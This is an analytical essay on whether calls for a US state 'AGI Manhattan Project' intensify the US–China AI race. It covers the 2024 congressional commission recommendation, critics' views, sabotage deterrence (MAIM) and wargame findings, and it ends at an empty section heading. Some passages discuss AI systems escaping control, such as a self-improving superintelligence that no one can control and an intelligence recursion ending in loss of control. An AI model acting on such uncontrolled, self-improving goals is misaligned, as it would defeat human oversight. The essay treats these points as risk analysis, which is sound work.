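# Whether calls for an AGI Manhattan Project intensify the US–China race

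## The proposal for a state AGI project and the dispute over its effect on China

An "AGI Manhattan Project" is a proposal for the United States government to lead a crash program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all intellectual tasks. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China listed the proposal first among that year's recommendations. Private writers had argued for something similar earlier that year, most prominently Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

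Critics argue that even an official call for a state AGI project gives Chinese leaders reason to think the United States is seeking dominance, and that they might respond by starting their own program or trying to sabotage the American one. Defenders answer that China is already racing and would continue even if the United States made no such call.

### What the terms mean

AGI has no agreed test. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe it as AI that would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. A program that drafts contracts better than any lawyer but cannot plan a chemistry experiment would not qualify. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. But Rendall and colleagues note that many now expect AGI within a decade,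 and a few writers maintain that it is already here.

Superintelligence would be more capable than AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Having AGI would be roughly like hiring another excellent weapons engineer, whereas a superintelligence could produce designs that no engineer can follow. Much of the worry about AGI is about how soon superintelligence would come after it. Once AI can do AI research, each generation could help build the next, faster and faster, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. A country a few months ahead at AGI might then be far ahead at superintelligence before anybody could respond.

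How much it matters to be first depends on whether a government has AGI or superintelligence in mind. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that with AGI the advantage might go to the country that spreads the technology through its economy, whoever invented it. Superintelligence, by contrast, could give its first owner a decisive military advantage, leaving rivals, including nuclear powers, unable to defend themselves or retaliate. But this would require both a very sudden jump in capability, since otherwise other states would keep up, and a system able to defeat nuclear deterrence.

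A crash program spends more money to finish sooner. Ordinarily, a government funds one approach and looks at the results before deciding whether to pay for the next stage. In a crash program, it funds several approaches at once, before anyone knows which will work, and accepts that some of the spending will produce nothing. The Manhattan Project built uranium enrichment plants and plutonium reactors at the same time because its leaders could not tell which would yield a weapon.

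The last term comes from the study of international relations. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Suppose a country builds missile defenses only to protect its cities. Its neighbor, whose safety depends on being able to strike back, doubts that its missiles would still get through, so it builds more. The first country takes the new missiles as proof that it needed the defenses, and the two end up in an arms race that neither government wanted.

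AI is prone to this problem. Inspectors can count planes and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues observe that AI capability is hard to count, so each side has to guess what the other has. Outsiders also can't easily tell defense from attack, because a system that finds security holes for its owner to patch can also find them in someone else's network. Rendall and colleagues warn that the mere prospect of a first mover taking over the world risks setting off "an intense security dilemma and arms race".

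### The wartime model

The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It too grew out of fear of a rival. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with help from the physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling the metal. Roosevelt reacted cautiously, and the United States did not commit to a full-scale effort until 1942, after Pearl Harbor.

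The Army Corps of Engineers then ran the work under Brigadier General Leslie Groves. Fehner and Gosling (2012), in *The Manhattan Project*, a history written for the Department of Energy, put its peak workforce at 130,000 and its spending by the end of the war at $2.2 billion, with plant and payroll on the scale of the car industry. The project spent hundreds of millions of dollars on unproven processes. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Groves eventually backed three methods of enriching uranium, while reactors at Hanford in Washington State produced plutonium.

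Private companies did much of the building for the Manhattan Project under contract. Some came in "kicking and screaming", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014), since most already had more war work than they could comfortably handle. The chemical company DuPont still resented charges that it had profiteered in the previous war. It agreed to work for one dollar over its costs, offered its patents to the government and promised to leave the bomb business afterwards, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

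This use of contracts made the project attractive as a model for AI. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to the others, told Axios (2025) that the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as he said it had with industry for the bomb and the Apollo moon program. The comparison is fair in this respect, since private firms have most of the skill and machines, and the government can provide money and the legal power to give an order priority.

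The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails on secrecy. Atomic Archive calls speed and secrecy "the watchwords" of the wartime effort, and most Americans learned of it only after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Einstein made his case in a private letter, but the case for an AGI project appeared in a public document that officials in Beijing could download freely. The wartime record is therefore a better guide to how rivals treat a secret project than to how they treat an open appeal for one.

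### What the commission recommended

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000 to monitor how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. According to its *About Us* page, the Senate's two party leaders, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader each appoint three of its 12 members to renewable two-year terms. The members hold hearings, publish an annual report and make recommendations, which Congress is free to ignore. They cannot spend program money, direct an agency or set policy. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Anna Tong of Reuters described the commission as known for hawkish proposals.

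The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (November 19, 2024) contains 32 recommendations, ten of which the members singled out as most important. In the first of those ten, the commission asked Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. All 12 members voted to approve and submit the report. Because the report also covers trade, Taiwan and unsafe consumer goods, the vote is weaker evidence of agreement on AGI than critics or supporters suggest when they call this recommendation "unanimous."

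The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine that met the second description would be well on the way to superintelligence, which is what talk of decisive military advantage properly applies to. A foreign reader who took the definition literally would have some reason to find it more alarming than the term "AGI" alone.

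The first of two specific measures was for Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and the funding to go with it, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress usually appropriates money a year at a time, so multiyear contracts would let a company build a large data center with some confidence that the government, its biggest customer, will still be paying when the building is finished.

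Congress would also direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX" rating to items in what the commission called the artificial intelligence ecosystem. The rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which is based on the Defense Production Act of 1950. That law lets the president require companies to accept certain defense and energy orders and fill them ahead of others. *Subpart 11.6* of the federal procurement rules describes the system's two ratings. A DO order takes preference over ordinary commercial orders, and a DX order takes preference over both. If a power utility and a DX-rated data center both wanted transformers from the same factory, the factory would have to serve the data center first if that were necessary to meet its delivery date.

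The vast majority of Pentagon contracts carry DO ratings, while only the secretary of defense can approve a DX rating. In December 2022, the Department of Defense (2022) had only sixteen entries on its DX list, including the Trident and Minuteman III nuclear missiles, the B-2 bomber and the president's aircraft. Adding AI hardware to that list would strongly signal that it is a priority.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide for companies, *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024), the rules bind every firm physically located in the United States, including foreign-owned ones, but have no legal force abroad. A DX order could move an American project to the front of the line at a plant in Arizona, but it could not compel plants in Taiwan, where a large share of the world's advanced chips is made, to do the same.

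The recommendation does not specify a budget, lead agency or timetable, and it does not address secrecy or how to keep the resulting system under control. Kuiken told Axios that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". The item describes a race without mentioning China, though the commission's name leaves little doubt that China is the rival.

### Call, project and rivalry

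Arguments about the proposal tend to run together the call, the project and the wider technological rivalry between the two countries.

The call for a state AGI project is public advocacy, made in the commission's recommendation and in similar essays and speeches. It does not itself buy any chips, so any effect it has in China comes through what people there conclude about American intentions.

A state AGI project could alarm a rival even if nobody had advocated it in public, because it would produce real capability and because the scale of its contracts, staff, data centers and electricity use would make it hard to hide.

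The US–China rivalry is older and much broader than the commission's proposal, and includes export controls, industrial subsidies and military uses of AI well short of AGI. The ten leading recommendations in the commission's 2024 report also included tighter enforcement of export controls, an office to block American investment in sensitive Chinese technology and an end to China's normal trade status. A month after the report came out, Katzke and Futerman judged that the dominant aim in American politics was still a general technological lead over China, which they argue the United States can pursue without racing to superintelligence.

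The distinction between the rivalry, a project, and the call for one affects what counts as evidence. If Beijing spends more on domestic chipmaking after Washington tightens export controls, it is responding to the rivalry, and the spending shows almost nothing about the effect of a commission's recommendation. A Chinese plan to disable a half-built American data center would be a response to a project. To show that the call itself had an effect, a critic would need something closer to Chinese officials changing course because of what Americans had said they wanted.

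The recommendation's own effect on China is hard to isolate, and not all critics try. Rendall and colleagues treat it as part of a larger "race narrative", alongside statements by President Trump and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and make a claim about the accumulated effect of such talk.

It is also consistent to favor export controls but oppose a state AGI project or, less commonly, to want the project but regret the publicity.

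### Two ways to make matters worse, and the reply

One feared result is a matching program, a Chinese state effort to build AGI that Beijing starts or enlarges in response to an American one. For a call to produce such a program, Chinese leaders would first have to notice it and take it as a sign of what the American government will do. They would then have to believe that AGI is achievable and that coming second would be intolerable, and find the money and the chips. American advocates could afterwards cite the Chinese program as proof that they had been right, completing the cycle of a security dilemma. The journalist Garrison Lovely takes this view of the commission's proposal. On the day it was released, he objected in *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race* that it rested on "threadbare evidence". Rendall and colleagues argue that even if China is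 not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the American narrative takes hold.

The other feared result is preventive sabotage, meaning covert or open action to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, ranging from a cyberattack on a training run to a strike on a data center. Racing and sabotage follow from the same belief about what is at stake, but a government has more reason to choose sabotage if it expects to lose the race. It might also do both, using sabotage to buy time for its own program. A call for a state project could prompt Chinese planners to prepare, but they would have nothing new to attack until Washington began to build. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state project would provoke sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) have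 since defended this view against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Katzke and Futerman also expect a state project to provoke intervention, and they reach that conclusion from the premises of those who want to race.

Supporters of the project reply to both fears that the race exists whatever Americans say. They argue that China pursues advanced AI for its own reasons and that American restraint would hand it the lead. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission and then an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Kuiken and Aschenbrenner take much the same position.

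The two sides contradict each other less directly than they appear to, because a call for a state project can speed up a race that is already under way. To dismiss the criticism altogether, defenders have to show that American advocacy adds nothing to what Beijing would have done anyway. Critics have to show that in November 2024 the Chinese leadership still had a decision to make about AGI, and that a call from an advisory body in Washington could influence it.

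## The case that the calls help create the race they warn of

Critics of the call say that China is not yet making an all-out bid for AGI, and that a public American bid for dominance would persuade its leaders to start one. They add that China can mobilize quickly once its leaders give the order. The American lead would then shrink, and the call would have helped start the race that its supporters said they were responding to.

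People who call for an AGI Manhattan Project want the United States to keep its lead, and the argument against their calls starts from the same aim. It can persuade anyone who thinks the United States is ahead and wants to stay there, even if they don't believe AGI is dangerous. After two weeks of conversations in China, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, concluded that an American who wants to keep the technological lead should stay quiet and hope that nothing changes.

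### From race rhetoric to "dangerous fiction"

The worry is older than the commission's proposal. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, first set it out in November 2017, a few months after China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), they considered the risks of talking about a race as well as the risks of running one. They listed dangers including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict, and looked for other ways of describing AI development that might encourage countries to cooperate. The paper shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society.

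In that paper they accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected "real shifts in strategy", including China's announced ambitions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. He wrote that the story of the two countries racing to dominate the world through AI "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He argued that there is no race if only one side is trying to win it, and that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. In the 2026 book version, which Rendall and colleagues cite, he concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

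He and three co-authors then traced who had told the story and what they stood to gain from it. One of them drew on that work for Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned them about Chinese competitors. In 2024, opponents of a California bill to require safety tests for powerful models said it would give China the lead. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Altman was using the phrase about China seven years before the commission recommended an American project.

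A motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false, and Rendall and colleagues allow that some of the people who tell the story probably believe it. The 2018 argument could hold even if the story is true. If Beijing turned out to have been running a secret crash program since 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh's later claim would be wrong, but race talk could still be making a real competition more dangerous.

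### Whether China had already begun

Garrison Lovely went through the commission's report the day it came out and found nothing to support Jacob Helberg's statement to Reuters that China was racing to AGI. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, he noted that the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages that recommend racing to build it. Helberg did not reply to his request for comment.

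Lovely also objected that the commission defined AGI in two ways, which he thought left it unclear what achieving the goal would mean. He found other mistakes, such as references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". These suggest that few AI specialists checked the text, though they have no bearing on what Beijing is doing.

He complained that the commissioners had asked for a wartime effort without showing that China was racing, though he was careful not to claim that it wasn't. He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, a Soviet lead that did not exist. The complaint is fair, but the report's lack of evidence doesn't show that China isn't racing, so critics need other evidence to support their own account of China.

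Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University who has founded several technology companies, was finishing a three-week trip to China when the commission's report appeared. He said on his podcast that he had lectured at universities and at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and had met "top venture capitalists and technologists" in Beijing. He found "quiet confidence" among all these groups that nothing the United States did would stop China's rise. Hsu did not say how many people he had talked to about AI, and he told listeners that he was keeping much of what he had learned confidential. The people he met were the sort a visiting physicist and entrepreneur would be likely to meet, and he did not say that any of them spoke for China's leadership.

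Hsu's account entered the argument about AGI largely through the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who summarized it in a comment on Lovely's article. "There is no Chinese Manhattan Project," Gwern wrote. "There is no race." In Gwern's version, China has no interest in an AI arms race and is content to be a fast follower, letting others pay for a breakthrough, then copying it and spreading it cheaply. Americans could chase AGI, and China would later do to them what the carmaker BYD has done to Tesla. According to Gwern, nobody in China would spend a billion dollars on a single training run without enthusiastic backing from the very top.

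That is a loose rendering of what Hsu said. One reader who compared the two called it "somewhat lossy", and Hsu himself posted clarifications. In the podcast, he said that China would not fall far behind in the race for AGI or superintelligence, and that it had national plans to build data centers and produce the chips and power for them. In his clarifications, he added that government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier, and that China would pursue obvious breakthroughs in a coordinated way. The difference he saw was that fewer people in China expected AI to doom humanity or transform everything, and certainly no one in the top government posts did. His account fits a country that is investing heavily and has not opted out of the race, even if it has no special fervor about AGI.

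Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society who has worked in the field for decades, gave a broadly similar account in 2026 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He said that one or two Chinese labs might share the American belief that AGI is worth betting everything on, but that they were a minority. He said the government's aim was to get good enough AI into as much of industry as possible. Because he spoke on the record, his account is easier to check than those of Hsu's contacts, but it describes China a year and a half after the commission's report.

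Some evidence points the other way. *Wuhan’s AI Development*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, describes a trial of a different route to AGI, in which AI agents learn by interacting with their surroundings. An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a partner, and there are plans to extend the approach nationwide. Americans who look only for giant data centers and language models could miss such a program.

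The claim that China had not begun an all-out bid by November 2024 is still the best supported part of the critics' case. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country yet shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China is not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public". That qualification is necessary because a government that wanted to build AGI in secret would try to give the same impression. The stronger claim that Beijing has no interest in AGI rests mainly on Gwern's summary, and Hsu's own words are evidence against it.

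### Whether a call would change Beijing's mind

Todd asked people in China what might trigger a change of attitude. Most said they did not know. One suggestion was that a high-profile AI project led by the American state would do so fastest, especially if its explicit goal was American dominance. Todd inferred that calls for a Manhattan Project "might easily be self-defeating".

That is thin support for the claim the whole argument depends on. It was a single suggestion from a set of private, informal conversations in which most people had no answer. A visitor can learn a good deal from such conversations about what Chinese researchers are working on and how much money they have, but it is much harder for anyone to report how the top leadership would react to an American program that does not exist. The suggestion was also about a project, and Todd extended it to calls for one. It supports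 that extension only if Beijing treats advocacy as advance notice of a project, or if the advocacy succeeds.

Arguments from history have the same gap. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the case for an American bid for decisive advantage works only if other countries do not react, and it cites nuclear weapons and the space race as examples of rivals reacting. In both cases, though, the rival was responding to something the other side had built and publicly demonstrated. Critics tend to rely on common sense to argue that talk alone can provoke a rival. One of the experts in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* said that leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race "will react accordingly". That may be true, but it leaves open whether an American commission can make Chinese leaders believe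 they are in such a race.

Critics use international relations theory to explain more fully how that might happen. Two main tenets of what Leopold Aschenbrenner calls his "AGI realism" are that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. Critics reply that governments choose which technologies to treat as security threats, a process scholars call securitization, and that the same technology can be treated as an industrial tool or as a weapon. According to Transformer, Chinese planners have so far compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The critics argue that if Washington insists AI is more like the bomb, Beijing may come to agree, and Americans who described a security race will have helped to produce one. They add that when one state seeks dominance, others tend to build up their own strength or join forces against it.

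This makes some Chinese reaction plausible, but the theory can't predict how large it would be or what would trigger it. The theory also applies to much that Washington had done before the commission voted, which already gave Chinese leaders ample reason to suspect hostile intent. By November 2024, American controls on advanced chips had been in place for two years, and Hsu's contacts told him that those controls had pushed the Chinese chip industry into closer coordination.

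There is a little evidence that American rhetoric affects the AI debate in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Transformer reports that at one meeting a Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Critics are right to take this harm to Chinese advocates of caution seriously. But the rhetoric came from the administration itself, and the participant did not say that anyone had ordered a crash program.

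Other Chinese commentary on American programs has been less alarmed. Li (2025), in *America's Genesis Mission*, discussed a federal program that was expected to use the national laboratories' supercomputers. Li Yan, who directs a technology and cybersecurity institute at a government think tank in Beijing, wrote that the Manhattan Project's way of concentrating resources on a single breakthrough does not suit the AI era. An article written for foreign readers is a poor guide to what officials say in private, but this one shows that a well-placed Chinese analyst can conclude that Americans who compare such a program to the Manhattan Project have misunderstood the technology.

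The critics' case is also in some tension with itself. If Chinese leaders think imminent AGI is an American fantasy, they may dismiss a commission's enthusiasm for it as more of the same. If much of the race talk is corporate salesmanship, their analysts can notice that too. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, startled American investors in January 2025 with a cheap and capable model, but Graylin said the Chinese government neither knew nor cared about the company until its models succeeded. His account suggests that a working American system would do far more to change minds in Beijing than a recommendation to build one.

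The step from a call to a Chinese decision to race is therefore the weakest part of the argument. It could still be sound, since a series of official American statements might well sway a government that is undecided about AGI. Rendall and colleagues defend this version of the idea. But nobody has yet identified a Chinese decision that resulted from such statements.

### How fast China could follow

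The claim that China could mobilize quickly is better supported. Gwern took from Hsu that Chinese science is poor at daring leaps but excellent at following up once it has a clear target and government orders. Hsu's corrections don't contradict the point about following up. Hsu had lectured at the Chinese Academy of Sciences beneath portraits of the scientists who developed China's hydrogen bomb, long-range missiles and first satellite under a state program of this kind.

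Chips are the main obstacle. Hsu's contacts conceded that China might wait years for its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on the most advanced chips. Government orders cannot quickly remove that constraint. Todd implicitly recognizes this by making an exception to the advice to keep quiet, which is to say that if Washington does go ahead with a project, it will need much stricter export restrictions. On this view, a public American project might not be disastrous as long as China could not get the hardware to match it.

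By mid-2026 the constraint looked looser. Graylin described a Chinese food delivery company that had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, on a cluster of 50,000 Huawei chips. He estimated that the model was a few months behind the best publicly available American models. This makes a quick Chinese response more plausible than it was when the commission reported, though one company's success does not show that China could supply a national crash program with domestic chips.

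Even a quick Chinese response would shrink the American lead only if China gained more from its program than the United States gained from its own, since a state project would presumably speed up American work too. There is some reason to expect that it would. Graylin estimated that the United States was spending over a trillion dollars a year on AI and China 50 to 80 billion, so an all-out government effort would have far more room to grow in China than in the United States. But his figures also weaken the critics' argument. If China can stay within a few months of the leaders on that budget, without trying especially hard for AGI, then the lead that critics want to protect by keeping quiet is already small.

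### What a winner would do with the lead

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks what the United States would do after winning. He supposes that it reaches AGI a year or two before China, which is plausible enough if only one side is racing. Xi Jinping then realizes his mistake and declares a national emergency, and China sets out to have its own AGI within a year. In the meantime, Washington could hack Chinese AI programs on a vast scale, seek a United Nations ban on rival AGIs and enforce it with air strikes, license the technology to Beijing, or simply enjoy a year of very fast growth. Gwern doubts that the advocates have settled on any of these options. He compares the drastic ones to the mathematician John von Neumann's proposal to bomb Moscow at once, which might in theory have preserved the American nuclear monopoly but which no president was going to carry out.

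In this scenario, Beijing reacts only once AGI has been built, so the scenario doesn't support the claim that advocacy would provoke a reaction. It is an objection to the project itself, and it would apply even if the commission had made its recommendation in secret.

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could reply that a year's lead at AGI might become an unbridgeable lead at superintelligence. Aschenbrenner proposed in June 2024 that the United States use part of such a lead to make the systems safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes China would not go to war to stop the project before it succeeded. It also assumes that Washington would make safety a priority once it was ahead, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. Graylin questions the explosion itself, arguing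 that any system, however intelligent, still needs experiments and access to the world to discover anything new, and that those take time. If he is right, the United States would have only the lead of roughly a year that Gwern describes.

Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, thinks the winner of an AGI race would not be in charge. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), published the day after the commission's report, he wrote, "An AGI race is a suicide race." He argued that a system better than people at general thinking would also be better at AI research, and could improve and copy itself very quickly. Nobody knows how to control such a system or give it reliable goals, and a race would leave no time to find out. He wanted the United States to build what he calls Tool AI for science, industry and defense instead. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan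 horse race*, makes the milder point that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

Tegmark overstated parts of his case. He accused the commissioners of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI was almost certainly controllable, but their recommendation did not discuss control. He also claimed a scientific consensus on the danger, but experts are more divided. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers, an alarming share but still a minority, thought power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043.

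He thinks a Chinese crash program would make matters worse because each serious competitor leaves everyone less time to learn how to control what they are building. Racing among American companies has the same effect, so his warning does not depend on how Beijing reacts to anything Americans say.

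## The case that a state project would invite sabotage

A government that expects to lose a race for superintelligence can try to stop the leader instead of speeding up its own work. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that China would do this if the United States set up a state project to build superintelligence first.

Their warning about a state project also counts against calls for one. If they are right, advocates are asking Congress to pay for something that China would probably cripple before it was finished, and are telling Chinese planners about it years in advance.

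### Why a rival would act first

Suppose the United States starts a project that looks likely to succeed. If the Americans keep control of the system, they can invent weapons faster than anyone can counter them, perhaps including a way around China's nuclear deterrent. If they lose control, the system threatens everyone, including China. Either result could be fatal to the Chinese state, so Hendrycks and his co-authors see no reason for Beijing to wait and find out which it will be. An American promise of good behavior would not help much because, as Oscar Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, nobody could hold the United States to it once the country was far enough ahead.

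The danger would be greatest during what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, an intelligence explosion with no people involved in the research. The authors think a country running one at full speed would very probably lose control of it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a recursion could also turn a small gap in time into an enormous gap in ability, so even the gap of months between American and Chinese labs in 2025 could be enough to frighten a rival.

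The paper describes the project as a compound in the American desert. The government fills it with chips obtained under the Defense Production Act, and top researchers move in, many of them Chinese nationals. Satellites could detect the construction, and missiles could reach the site. Burying it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data center and would raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Even then, insiders and hackers could do damage, and a rival could interfere during the long construction.

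The paper attributes this plan to the commission, but the commission's recommendation does not describe it. The commission asked for contracts that would go to companies with sites in many places, and its stated goal was AGI. The warning applies better to one giant site than to the program it proposed.

Sabotage here ranges from quiet interference with a project's computers to an open military strike. The authors cite Stuxnet as a precedent. This computer worm, which came to light in 2010, damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment program, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It shows that governments will sabotage a rival's strategic technology in peacetime. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and it replaced the centrifuges and went on enriching uranium. A state that sabotaged an American project would be confronting a nuclear power, and governments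 have been more cautious about that. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program in the 1960s but held back.

### From an American project to a standoff

A branching diagram in the paper shows the possible outcomes of a US project. China first either sabotages the project or lets it go ahead. If China holds back, one of the two countries pulls ahead, and the leader either controls its recursion or fails to. Failure ends in what the authors call omnicide, the death of everyone. Success may give the leader a superweapon, which it uses to crush the other country. If success doesn't produce a superweapon, the outcome is "escalation".

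There are three possible outcomes if the United States leads and the same three if China does, and an American president would want at most one of the six. The authors think even the path that sounds harmless would turn out badly. In their example, the United States gets ahead and keeps control but ends up with neither a superintelligence nor a superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, but Beijing still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. The authors call extreme escalation the typical outcome of such a project.

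The diagram has no probabilities on its branches, so "typical" is the authors' judgment, and the number of bad endings doesn't show how likely they are. "Escalation" could mean an angry statement or a war. The diagram also has no branch for the outcome Aschenbrenner hoped for, in which the United States gets a controlled lead and uses it to negotiate.

The authors think the vulnerability that makes a project dangerous could also keep the peace. Their model is the Cold War nuclear standoff. Each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither attacked, and in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 they agreed to limit the defenses that might have upset this balance. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is supposed to work similarly. Each country leaves its largest AI projects open to disruption and knows that a dash for superintelligence would be sabotaged, so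 neither attempts one.

According to the paper, this standoff exists by default but has to be maintained. Governments should tell each other which projects they would find intolerable, and accept inspections so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs chatbots. They should also build large data centers far from cities and leave them unfortified. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the arrangement will hold for some years, until governments can replace it with one that relies more on verification.

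The paper predicts that a bid for dominance would provoke an attack, and it proposes MAIM as a way to keep the peace under that threat. Many of its critics object to the proposal. Even if they are right, an advocate of a state project has reason to worry about the prediction.

### When a project could avoid an attack

Katzke and Futerman reached the same prediction three months earlier by accepting the advocates' premise. If superintelligence would bring a military advantage decisive enough to defeat nuclear deterrence, an American project would threaten to leave China and Russia unprotected. They would have to act before the project succeeded, because afterwards they would have no defense. They might see a limited attack, perhaps without nuclear weapons, as the smaller risk.

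Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a project to avoid a serious risk of war. First, the United States' nuclear-armed rivals might not have recognized what superintelligence means. But then the United States would have no reason to race, because its motive is fear that those rivals are racing. Second, Washington might deceive its rivals about its progress, but a project this large would be visible in its electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Third, China might believe it can win. It would then have little reason to risk a war, but the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

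The possibility that a rival is unaware is dismissed too quickly. An advocate might want to finish before Beijing notices, which is a reason to race even if China isn't racing. Hsu's and Graylin's accounts suggest that China was roughly in that position. If so, a quiet American project might have been safe from attack for a while, and a loud campaign for one would probably end that safety.

China may also be more confident that it can keep up than Katzke and Futerman allow. Delaney lists this confidence among the reasons China might leave an American project alone. If China expects to copy each breakthrough within months, it has no need to start a war over one.

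If the project's security is weak, China can steal the finished model or the research behind it and keep pace cheaply, as the Soviet Union did with secrets from the Manhattan Project. If security is strong, China cannot keep pace by theft and has more reason to strike. Very tight security would probably also mean concentrating the project in fewer places, where a single attack could do more damage. Katzke and Futerman present this as a dilemma, though security comes in degrees. Partial leaks might leave China behind but close enough to feel safe. Advocates of American dominance would not want that outcome, but it is better than a war.

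They also noticed that advocates of an American lead had made statements that gave rivals a motive for sabotage. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and imagined an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The purpose of that advantage would be clear to a Chinese or Russian official who read this. The two authors conclude from these dangers that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

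The argument that a state project would invite sabotage depends on superintelligence being able to overcome nuclear deterrence, which is doubtful. Delaney notes that governments can cut nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and that even an ingenious attempt to disable an arsenal might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. Katzke and Futerman do not need the assumption to be true, since they are arguing with people who hold it. But Chinese leaders who doubted it would have much less reason to attack, whatever Americans believed.

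### What players did in 43 games

Nobody has seen two great powers race to superintelligence, but people have simulated such a race in a tabletop exercise called Intelligence Rising. They play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. The exercise began as free-form role-play in 2018 and became a structured game the next year. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total. An outside specialist used a structured process to question the three lead facilitators about what they had seen.

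The games' facilitators said that races often split players into an American and a Chinese bloc, and that the losing bloc then used military force to keep the winner from deploying its AI. Players in second place seemed to feel justified in doing so, because no treaty guaranteed their country's independence once the other side deployed its system. Running the games made the facilitators much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. They also came to think that a promise to respect the autonomy of both democratic and nondemocratic governments was critical to a good result.

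Other patterns fit less well with the idea of a lone American project being attacked. Teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so nobody dominated. Theft of models or research secrets was one of the most common events, which suggests that players in second place tried to catch up as well as attack. When players used force before the endgame, it was mostly over Taiwan.

The games are weak evidence about Beijing. The players risked nothing by starting a war. The designers wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and they based the rules on the assumption that AI would become radically transformative, which real Chinese leaders may not believe. The findings rest on the memories and judgments of three facilitators. They also found that even American players struggled to switch from portraying a president of one party to portraying one of the other, so it would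 be unwise to treat an outsider's portrayal of the Chinese leadership as a forecast.

The games do show that the reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy* is not unique to its authors. Different groups, when they were second in a race, repeatedly decided that attacking made sense. But they attacked late, to stop a finished or nearly finished system from going into use, whereas MAIM depends on governments acting earlier. Real leaders who waited that long might miss their chance.

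### Knowing when to strike

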